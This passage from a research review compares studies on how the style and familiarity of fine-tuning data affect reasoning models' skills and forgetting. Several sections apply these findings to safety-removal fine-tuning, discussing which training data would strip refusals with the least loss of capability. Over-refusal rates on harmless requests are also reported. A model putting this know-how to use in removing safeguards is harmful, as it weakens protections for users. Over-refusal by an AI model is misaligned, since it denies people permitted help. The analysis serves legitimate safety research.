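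R1-ACT has a similar problem because its traces for harmful requests all end with a fixed statement that no more thought is needed, which the rewording also removes. STAR-1 has varied traces with several paragraphs of reasoning each, and rewording it helped least. Across the three datasets, rewording helped much more where the original text was repetitive. Repetition and familiarity could explain this pattern equally well.

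In STAR-1, the rewording may even have made the traces less natural. The originals read like someone thinking aloud, with openings such as "Okay, so" and an occasional "Hmm". The reworded example is a short summary under headings for the decision and the plan. The target model produced it by rewording text it hadn't written, not by reasoning about the request unaided. STAR-1's reworded traces are also short and contain few expressions of doubt, like the guided solutions that weakened Kim and colleagues' model.

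Some of the apparent loss of reasoning is probably refusal, because a refused mathematics problem counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have solved it. After training on DirectRefusal in its original wording, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 100%. Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap between s1.1-7B's answers before and after this training to repeated safety phrases. In the ThinkSafe experiments, the same kind of data made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of such requests.

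The tests' token limits add uncertainty. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, whereas Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768. A model trained to reason at length may run out of tokens before it answers. This could be why s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro before safety training, half the 57.4 of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. After safety training with R1-ACT, it scored 4.3, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so it must often have failed to choose an option.

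The limit doesn't consistently favour one dataset. It lowers the original model's score, which makes the tax look smaller than it is, but it doesn't penalise models that have learned to think briefly. With STAR-1, the MMLU-Pro score was 11.0 after training on the original wording and 7.6 after training on the reworded version, while the other three scores rose. Without MMLU-Pro, the gain from rewording STAR-1 would have been 5.7 points instead of 3.4.

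Two measurements of the same combination show how much such details can matter. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and measured 48.8% on MATH500. Xie and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, with the same step size and number of passes, and measured 74.4%. Before this training, the two groups measured the model at 91.6% and 92.6%.

The strength of the training probably matters even more. In the ThinkSafe experiments, DirectRefusal never lowered a model's score by more than five points, compared with 39 for s1.1-7B. Lee and colleagues used LoRA and smaller steps for ThinkSafe, while Xie and colleagues changed all the weights in their main runs. STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points, but Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 1.1 in other models. They also trained all the weights, but with steps a fifth of the size.

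Xie and colleagues also tried a form of LoRA. After training on reworded DirectRefusal data, the model gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests and its reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2. This is good evidence that the tax is avoidable, but the experiment doesn't compare the two wordings well because training on the original data had almost no effect. It left five of the model's scores unchanged, including all three that make up the safety average.

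### From adding refusals to removing them

If unfamiliar wording disrupts reasoning when the training answers are refusals, it probably also does so when they are compliant answers, as in safety removal. Supervised fine-tuning makes the training tokens more likely in the same way in both cases. In these experiments, the damage also appeared in mathematics and science, far from the subject of the training, and sometimes without any gain in safety. This suggests that the wording of the answers caused the damage, rather than the behavior they were meant to teach.

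The size of the effect is harder to carry over to safety removal. Refusals are short, and a bad set of them teaches a reasoning model to stop thinking. A full answer to a harmful request is much more like the model's usual output, with steps and explanations, so training on it may do less damage. But it is also longer and contains more of its author's wording. The short answers from Alpaca-7B in Feng and colleagues' experiments may be closer to DirectRefusal than to such full answers.

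The biggest difference between adding safety and removing it is how easily the target model produces the wanted answers. Reasoning models can usually refuse already. Once Lee and colleagues had added their instruction, the classifier rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful requests and 12.9% of R1-Distill-1.5B's. They warn that this depends on earlier safety training, and that a model without any might not produce usable refusals. For safety removal, the wanted answers are ones that a model with strong safety training seldom gives.

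In another of their experiments, the model had to supply the answers without the added instruction. They sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. If a model answers a request safely with probability a, the request is kept with probability a⁵, which is 59% when a is 0.9 but only 3% when a is 0.5. The resulting data consisted mostly of requests that the model already handled well. Training on it did not make Qwen3-8B safer. Its average failure rate was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before.

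In safety removal, the same selection would favour requests that the model already answers. Training on such data might preserve reasoning only because it changes the model very little. Rewording could also fail, because a model that refuses to write a harmful answer may refuse to reword one. Under the rule used by Xie and colleagues, the outside text would then stay in the training data.

Qwen2.5-7B seldom complied at first, but it did so often enough for Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning to work. Many open reasoning models comply far more often. Before any safety training by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test, and R1-Distill-1.5B to 67%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their approach to make unsafe training data, but argue that it would add little for models like these. The results are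 therefore most likely to carry over to models that refuse inconsistently, which are also the models with the least safety training to remove.

The harmless requests in ThinkSafe's training data may also protect the target model's reasoning, regardless of who wrote the refusals. When Lee and colleagues added a stronger penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average rose from 43.97 to 45.5, slightly above where it had started. Safety-removal datasets often contain only harmful requests, and training on such a dataset would lack this protection even if the target model had written every answer.

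## Experiments that separate the correctness of an answer from its familiarity

It is hard to check whether a harmful answer is correct, so safety-removal experiments can't easily show whether a weak model's answers damage the model trained on them because they are wrong or because they are unfamiliar. Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which lets researchers compare right answers in unfamiliar wording with wrong answers in familiar wording. These experiments show that familiarity has an effect separate from correctness, but that reasoning that is wrong throughout still damages the model, however familiar it looks.

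### Right answers from people and wrong ones from a model

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on correct solutions written by people and on solutions written by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger Google model. Gemma attempted each problem 64 times. Where possible, the researchers kept one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong one, and trained on the two kinds separately. In some runs they also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, a test of short Python programs.

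| Test | Model trained | Human, right | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 | – |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 | – |
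| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

In eight of the ten rows, training on wrong solutions from a model led to higher scores than training on correct solutions from people. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on MATH and GSM8K, where it had already reached 53% and 69% before this training and had little left to learn.

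Each score is the best the model reached during training, which can overstate how well an unstable run did. Averaged over the whole run, Llama-3.1-8B did better on MATH when trained on human solutions (17%) than on wrong model-written ones (15%). The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable because the researchers repeated the experiment five times. Its average was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong model-written ones and 22.3% with right model-written ones. Replacing right human solutions with right model-written ones therefore raised the average by 6.1 points, while replacing model-written solutions that had wrong final answers with ones that had right answers raised it by 4.0.

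These models had only been pretrained, so the scores measure how much they learned, not how much they lost. Some of what they learned was probably how to set out an answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved 4% of GSM8K problems when the prompt contained only the problem and 39% when it also included four worked examples, the same score it got after training on human solutions. GSM8K's human solutions are only a few lines long and full of calculator notation, so they differ from a model's solutions in length and format as well as wording.

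### How wrong the wrong answers were

A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, 24 kilos of sugar are divided equally among four bags, then one bag tears and loses half its sugar. The larger model correctly worked out that each bag held 6 kilos and the torn one kept 3, but then counted 3 kilos for every bag and answered 12 instead of 21. Chandra and colleagues read ten of its wrong solutions and found that six had only minor problems like this. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four reached it by luck through faulty reasoning. Sorting solutions by their final answers therefore only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

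Other experiments support this explanation. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained on 25,778 incorrect reasoning traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on 22,222 correct ones. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that adding traces with wrong answers to the training data improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and they point out that such traces often contain valid steps. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret found in 2025 that a model learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

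To find out how much error a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write solutions that were wrong at every step. One problem says that 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons and asks how many 4 gallons take. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by a cube root and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such solutions with right ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture:

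| Share of fully flawed solutions | Score on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| All | 8% | 0.59 |
| Human solutions, for comparison | 17% | 0.86 |

The starting loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. By this measure, the nonsense was as familiar to the model as the right solutions, and far more familiar than the human ones. Training on it still lowered the model's score from 12% to 8%, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a set of answers is safe to train on.

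Correctness also made a large difference on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The three models tested solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on correct solutions from the larger model, but only 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones. A Countdown answer is one exact sequence of operations, so a wrong one probably contains less worth copying than a long algebraic argument with an error at the end.

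### What paraphrasing changed

Paraphrasing, like Xie and colleagues' rewording of safety data, is meant to change only the wording of a solution. It raised the score in all five cases in the table, by 3 to 18 points. For Gemma-2-9B, the paraphrased human solutions even led to a higher score than the larger model's correct solutions.

Yet the paraphrases were barely more familiar to the base model than the originals, with a perplexity of 3.873 compared with 3.996. This is a difference of 0.03 per token in average −log p, whereas the starting losses of the human and model-written solutions differ by 0.29. Although the two calculations don't match exactly, paraphrasing seems to have closed only about a tenth of the gap in familiarity but half of the gap in Gemma-2-2B's MATH scores.

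Something other than average familiarity probably contributed to the rise in scores. In the one example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with a line beginning "Final Answer", in the exact form that the test prompt specifies, while the human original has no such line. If this example is typical, the paraphrases also taught the model to present its answer in that form. The researchers attribute the rise to a closer match with the model's distribution, which is plausible, but they measured only the scores and a small change in perplexity.

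### A stronger model's corrections in two styles

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, had stronger models correct solutions written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The small model attempted 100,000 problems up to eight times each and reached a right answer on about 34,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then produced two improved versions of these solutions. It was first told to repair faults and smooth the reasoning with as few changes as possible, but its own style still appeared in the results. In the second version, it had to correct errors while keeping the small model's style. For comparison, GPT-5.2 also solved the same problems from scratch, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model corrected the solutions while keeping the small model's style.

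The researchers trained the small model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with a variant called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which gives unlikely tokens less weight. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

| Source of the solutions | Perplexity | Average tokens | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model | 1.52 | 413 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2, its own style | 1.85 | 335 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
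| Corrected by GPT-5.2, small model's style | 1.78 | 348 | – | 38.2 |
| Corrected by the larger Qwen, small model's style | 1.46 | 412 | – | 39.1 |
| The original dataset | 1.89 | 327 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2 from scratch | 2.69 | 417 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

The two versions of the GPT-5.2 corrections make the most useful comparison because the same model started from the same solutions and produced text of almost the same length. Changing the style raised accuracy from 34.1 to 38.2, slightly above the result for the small model's uncorrected solutions. The corrections evidently helped once they were in a form the small model could learn from. The result is also evidence against perplexity as the whole explanation, because the corrections in the small model's style were less familiar to it than its uncorrected solutions but led to higher accuracy.

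Under ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the least familiar solutions, which GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, gave the small model its best result, 23.3, just ahead of the 22.7 it reached with its own solutions. DFT itself changes how a model learns from unfamiliar text, although Qian and colleagues present it as a check that their finding doesn't depend on the training method. It multiplies the loss on each token by p, the token's current probability, so the upward push on the token's score is p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the push shrinks from 0.95 to 0.0475, while for one with a probability of 0.9 it shrinks only from 0.1 to 0.09. A model trained with DFT therefore learns little from improbable tokens and is bound to learn less from unfamiliar text, which contains more of them.

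DFT may also have helped when training on the GPT-5.2 corrections in the small model's style. GPT-5.2 added headings such as "Key elements" to many of them. In the first quarter of the solutions, one form of the word "Key" occurred nearly 7,000 times, with a typical probability of about one in 300,000. DFT gives almost no weight to such unlikely tokens, but each one would have had a strong effect in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers don't report ordinary fine-tuning on this set.

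The case for familiarity is stronger in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Training on its own solutions gave the best accuracy with both methods, 31.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 45.0 with DFT, compared with 29.2 and 36.6 for solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. In a separate series of DFT runs on the smaller model, that model's own solutions beat GPT-5.2's corrections by 3.0 and 5.4 points with large training steps, but only by 0.2 and 1.4 points with smaller ones.

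In this study, "quality" means the score that another language model gave the solutions, not a count of errors. The main scoring model rated the larger Qwen's corrections lowest of the six sets and the small model's own solutions second lowest, but with DFT the larger Qwen's corrections gave the best accuracy of all. The results contradict the assumption that the solutions a stronger model rates highest are the best to train on.

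### Content from a teacher, style from the student

When one model learns from another's answers, researchers call them the student and the teacher. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, had the two write each answer together, using a method called TESSY. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, and the student was Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, so bad training data could make it worse. The student starts with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see". The teacher then writes the substance of the solution until another connecting phrase is needed, and the student writes that phrase. Small classifiers decide where each contribution ends. The student also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

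The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with answers from several combinations of teacher and student. The table shows its scores on four sets of programming problems, three of them from LiveCodeBench (LCB):

| Training answers | LCB v5 | LCB v6 | LCB Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Student's, best of five | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
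| Student's, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 43.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Teacher's throughout | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The student got worse on every test when trained on the teacher's answers but improved on all of them when trained on TESSY's data, even though the teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in that data. The teacher's knowledge evidently didn't cause the decline, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the style of the connecting text.

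Other results suggest that the format of the final answer mattered at least as much. On two of the tests, scores fell most after training on answers in which the student did the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer. When the teacher wrote the final answers in TESSY's data, the student scored 24.4 on LCB Pro instead of 36.7, which eliminated the gain. In a programming test, a program has to find the code in the final answer and run it, so a new layout might lower the score even if the student can still solve the problem.

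TESSY's answers were also about 7,600 tokens shorter on average than the teacher's. The tests allowed 40,000 tokens for reasoning, and at that limit gpt-oss itself solved fewer OJBench problems than the TESSY pair did. It solved slightly more only when the researchers raised its limit to 64,000. A student that learns to reason at the teacher's length may therefore run out of tokens before it answers.

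Huang and colleagues gave gpt-oss an example of the student's style and told it to write that way. Its final answers looked very similar to the student's, but training on them still caused a severe drop. The researchers suspect that such an instruction has little effect on the style of the long reasoning before the answer.

Motif Technologies, a South Korean company, encountered a similar problem while building its own reasoning model. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 51.8 on LCB v5 before the company added reasoning traces from other models. Adding traces from Seed-OSS-36B raised the score to 63.7, while traces from the larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9. Training on another model's text therefore doesn't always do harm. Motif's explanation for the drop is that gpt-oss reasons in steps of a size and complexity that don't suit the student model. This is only a hypothesis,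 since the report doesn't measure how familiar either set of traces was to the student.

The largest losses in both studies followed training on gpt-oss's answers, so they may be partly due to something peculiar to that model. Huang and colleagues compared the word frequencies of several models and found DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss about equally similar to Qwen3-8B (0.846 and 0.849, where 1 means identical proportions). But gpt-oss's answers did more damage than R1's, and a difference in vocabulary doesn't explain why.

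### Keeping the answer and changing the reasoning

Two experiments hold the answers fixed and change only the reasoning that precedes them. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a student model on identical answers by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, preceded by one of two sets of reasoning traces. The student scored 59.2 and 60.1 on two programming tests after training on traces in the style of its own model family, but only 3.7 and 6.6 after training on the other set. Scores that low suggest that the model often failed to produce usable code. It seems to have kept its knowledge, because all five datasets in the study gave scores within 1.6 points of one another on three tests that need no reasoning trace.

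*WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect for Qwen3-8B trained to use websites. The researchers kept the correct clicks and keystrokes but had the model write its own reasons for them. Its success rate rose from 16.5% to 18.2% when it was trained on one selection of data, and from 17.0% to 21.2% with another. The test has 165 tasks, so these gains are about three and seven tasks.

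### What native style consists of

A model's native style is how it usually presents an answer, apart from the answer's facts and conclusions. In these experiments, it includes the model's wording, the size of its steps, and the length and format of its answers.

Differences in wording are the easiest to see. Qwen3-8B uses "example" and "how" far more often than its teachers do and tends to join its steps with the same few phrases. Huang and colleagues treat such phrases as irrelevant to solving the problem, but that is doubtful for expressions of uncertainty such as "wait", because Kim and colleagues link their loss to drops of up to 40% in mathematical reasoning across four models.

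Step size is how much reasoning each line contains. Qian and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about the ages of two people, the younger of whom is in high school. The small model tried the ages 13, 14, 15 and 16 in turn until the other person's age came out as a whole number. GPT-5.2 replaced these trials with one line about divisibility by five, even when instructed to keep the small model's style. The larger Qwen model kept the failed attempts. Style and content overlap here, because testing ages one by one is a different method from using divisibility. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also names notation, level of abstraction and step size as likely reasons a model learned more from its own traces than from those of the more capable DeepSeek-R1.

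Format includes numbered lists, the spacing of formulas, the markers between sections and the line that gives the answer. In *Hint Tuning*, replacing the words in the section markers with arbitrary ones made little difference to the score, but removing the markers lowered it sharply. Format may therefore affect a score far more than one would expect from its small share of the tokens.

None of these experiments changes one component while holding the others fixed. The researchers measured that training on some sets of answers works better than training on others, and that the better sets often have lower perplexity, different word frequencies or a different length. They inferred, but did not measure, that the student model wastes training on adapting to an unfamiliar style, or loses skills in doing so. Xie and colleagues' rewording of safety data has the same limitation, because it also changed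 how repetitive the text was.

### Where quality still matters

A model's own answers contain its own mistakes. In the puzzle about ages, the small model set up the wrong equation and reached the right answer, 25, by accident. The solution passed a check of its final answer, but training on it would make the faulty reasoning more likely. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong solutions, compared with 17% after training on the human ones, so training on its own writing wasn't enough to make up for the errors.

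Keeping only correct answers also limits the training data to problems the model can already solve. Gemma-2-2B correctly solved 1,295 of MATH's 7,500 training problems, while the larger Gemma model solved 5,809. The small model scored 19% after training on its own correct solutions and 23% after training on the larger model's. Some of that gap may come from the larger model's additional examples, which the small model couldn't have supplied.

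A model that is already well trained changes little when trained on its own answers. Qwen3-8B's scores changed by less than two points after training on its own best solutions to 80,000 programming problems. All the improvement in that study came from the teacher's content. When the student was shown the teacher's answer and wrote the reasoning itself, it didn't learn that content, and all four scores fell. It may be better to start from the student's own attempt. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a student that repaired its own draft using supplied evidence produced better training data than one that wrote a fresh solution.

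Weaker students have more to gain from a foreign teacher. Huang and colleagues found that training on gpt-oss's answers raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on LCB Pro from 17.6 to 24.2 but lowered Qwen3-8B's. They suggest that a foreign style can disrupt a model more if its earlier training was more thorough. The models in safety-removal experiments have usually been trained extensively, so in this respect they resemble Qwen3-8B more than the base models in *Shape of Thought*.

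Better answers from an outside source may therefore still damage such a model if their style is unfamiliar to it. The model's own answers are less likely to do so, but they can't supply technical knowledge it lacks.

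## How much a model forgets when it learns from its own answers

A model can learn a new skill equally well from two sets of answers and still forget more with one than with the other. Forgetting matters most for safety removal, because the training data rarely draws on the abilities that get worse. In experiments with harmless data, models usually forget less when they learn from answers they have just written. But recent work attributes much of that advantage to the size of the training steps, and some training on fixed text from other sources also causes little forgetting.

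### The same questions with two sets of answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because of its content or because of the process itself. They took 14,624 questions from each of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and trained Llama-3.2-1B either on the datasets' answers or on its own answers to the same questions. After each of five passes through the data, they counted how many of 440 harmful requests the model fulfilled.

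With both sets of questions, the model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the dataset's. One pass through its own answers to the Dolly questions made it slightly safer than before training, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times, which matters because the results are noisy. After four passes through Dolly's answers, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending only on the random seed.

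Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the answers in Dolly, but the model text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, although Fraser and colleagues describe both sets as human-written. The effect therefore appeared both when people wrote the answers and when a model did.

The experiment measured only harmfulness, so it can't show whether the model's reasoning got worse. The model may also have kept its refusals because it learned almost nothing. By the gradient argument, training on a model's own unselected answers causes no change on average at the start. How much safety training the model had to lose is also unclear, because Fraser and colleagues call it instruction-tuned but link to the version that Meta released without instruction tuning.

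### Forgetting when the model does learn something

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only correct answers and measuring what a model gained and lost. They trained two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: IFEval's checkable instructions, MMLU's general knowledge questions or Countdown's number puzzles. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two sets of safety questions.

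In the supervised runs, the answers came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model being trained wrote five answers to each question, and a method called GRPO compared their scores. The table also includes REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. A gain is the rise on the trained task in percentage points. A drop is the average fall on the other tests, so a negative drop is an improvement.

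| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain | Drop | REINFORCE: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
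| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues also tested conversation, which is closer to fluency than what most of these scores measure. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning. After supervised training, it won 23.5% when trained on IFEval, 11.6% when trained on MMLU and 0.0% when trained on Countdown.

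A win rate of zero suggests that the model had stopped replying normally. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated these experiments without Countdown, because the released training answers for that task contain no reasoning. The model may have learned to answer everything with a bare equation. If so, the Countdown results partly measure the effect of format, much like the losses that Zhang and colleagues found after training on final answers without working.

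### Whether the data or the algorithm protects the model

GRPO trains a model on fresh answers, compares each answer with the others in its group, and can penalise drift from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance of gains and drops stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

REINFORCE removes the comparison within the group and multiplies each answer's effect on the weights by that answer's score. Here a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so wrong answers have no effect and the method amounts to supervised training on correct answers the model has just written. It caused little forgetting in most runs, which suggests that a model doesn't need to learn from its bad answers to keep its abilities. This helps interpret the TokenBuncher comparison, where reinforcement learning could also make refusals less likely.

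REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, and a model that learns less usually forgets less. But this can't explain the MMLU result for Llama 3.1 8B. The model gained 8.6 points without any loss under REINFORCE, while under supervised training it gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of fresh answers to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning reduces KL(r ‖ p), where r is the source and p is the model, so the model has to spread its probability over everything the source writes. Reinforcement learning with a penalty reduces KL(p ‖ r), where r is now an ideal distribution that favours well-scored answers. This second divergence is large when the model writes answers that are unlikely under the ideal distribution, so the model can settle on a few good answers close to its existing ones.

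They illustrated this with a simulated model whose probability distribution had two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. When they trained it until it had largely learned the new task, the supervised objective reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reinforcement-learning objective left it nearly unchanged. With a single hump, the supervised objective reduced the overlap by 0.64 and the reinforcement-learning objective reduced it by 0.70. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model already having a separate hump for the new behaviour.

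In the two-hump case, the model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was further away. Compliant answers could be such a distant target for a model that almost never complies, but the simulation is too simple to show how distant.

### Why saved answers grow stale

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised training on correct answers that the target model had written before training started. The table gives the drops for their two smallest models.

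| Model | Trained task | Llama 3.3 70B's answers | Own answers, saved once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training on a model's own saved answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in only three of the six cases, and it always caused more than GRPO did. Having written the answers themselves was therefore not enough to protect these models from forgetting.

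As training changes a model, its saved answers become less representative of what it would now write. Suppose a model opens half its answers to a question with "First" and half with "To begin", and the saved answer opens with "First". The first pass on this answer raises the score of "First" by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the probability of "First" reaches 0.8, a pass still raises its score by 0.2, and further passes keep raising it until the model almost always opens with "First".

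Only 80% of fresh answers would open with "First", so their effects on the word's score would cancel out on average at any point in training. In a large saved dataset, the effects of the two openings also balance at first. But repeated passes teach the model which opening goes with which question, and if its style shifts for another reason, training on the old answers pulls it back toward its earlier style.

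Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each training pass. The models were at least as accurate as when they learned from the larger model's answers, and they forgot little or nothing. The answers can therefore come from a slightly earlier version of the model without much effect on accuracy or forgetting.

Training on answers from an earlier version of a model doesn't always make it forget much more than training on fresh ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model trained on successful programming answers, which its starting version had written with extra help in the prompt, with a model that learned from fresh attempts. The first averaged 41.4 on other tests, and the second averaged 42.4.

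Using the latest model's answers also doesn't make up for poor quality. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that protects old skills by mixing in the latest model's answers to earlier questions. Replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original data. The paper attributes the method's success to the on-policy distribution rather than quality alone, but this result suggests quality is necessary too.

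### Learning from ten versions of the model

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, tried to get the benefits of fresh answers without scoring them. Their method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, saves ten versions of the model during an ordinary supervised run and has each one answer the training questions. A new copy of the starting model then trains on a mixture of these answers, with a quarter of the examples coming from the original dataset.

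The table shows scores on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science that was not part of the training.

| Source of the answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| The model before training | 51.4 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| The model after supervised training | 48.3 | 45.2 | 60.8 |
| Mixture from ten versions | 65.4 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
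| Fresh answers (GRPO) | 66.7 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

Training on the mixture preserved almost as much of the model's earlier ability as GRPO did, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as it did from the larger model's answers. On MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62.8 with the mixture and 62.4 with the larger model's answers, but 57.1 with answers saved before training.

The mixture caused far less forgetting than the starting model's own answers, which is hard to explain. Both are fixed datasets, and the mixture should on average be less familiar to the starting model, because its later answers come from versions that had already learned from Llama 3.3 70B. The mixture may cause less forgetting because it has up to ten different answers per question, so training repeats any one wording less often. Training on ten answers per question from the starting model alone would help to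 test this.

Khan and colleagues attribute forgetting to a growing mismatch between the changing model and the fixed answers it trains on. They measure this mismatch as the loss on held-out questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, this loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. But the model's ARC-Challenge score had already fallen from 66.9 to 52.3 by step 1,000, and it lost only another 7.1 points by step 5,000. About two-thirds of the forgetting therefore happened before the mismatch began to grow by this measure.

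They also blame a loss of variety, because training on a single answer discourages equally good alternatives. The entropy of the model's answers to MATH problems was 2.45 before training. It fell to 0.85 with supervised training, 1.28 with the mixture, and 1.35 with GRPO. The methods that preserved more variety also forgot less, but even GRPO lost almost half of the entropy while forgetting very little.

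For any test scored from 0 to 1, Khan and colleagues prove that

|change in average score| ≤ average of √(2 · KL(p_new ‖ p_old))

where the average runs over the test questions. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. At 0.5 the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Whole answers often exceed that. Chen and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite direction, on questions from the trained task, and found values from 0.4 to 71 after GRPO and from 3 to 1,255 after supervised training. Nor did a smaller divergence always mean less forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B moved less when it learned MMLU from its saved answers than from the larger model's (39 compared with 48) but forgot more.

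### How much the step size explains

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the same training answers. They changed only the training steps, making each one five to ten times smaller and using fewer examples per step, so the model took more steps in every pass. A negative drop again means the model improved.

| Model | Trained task | Large steps: gain | Drop | Small steps: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
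|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| | IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
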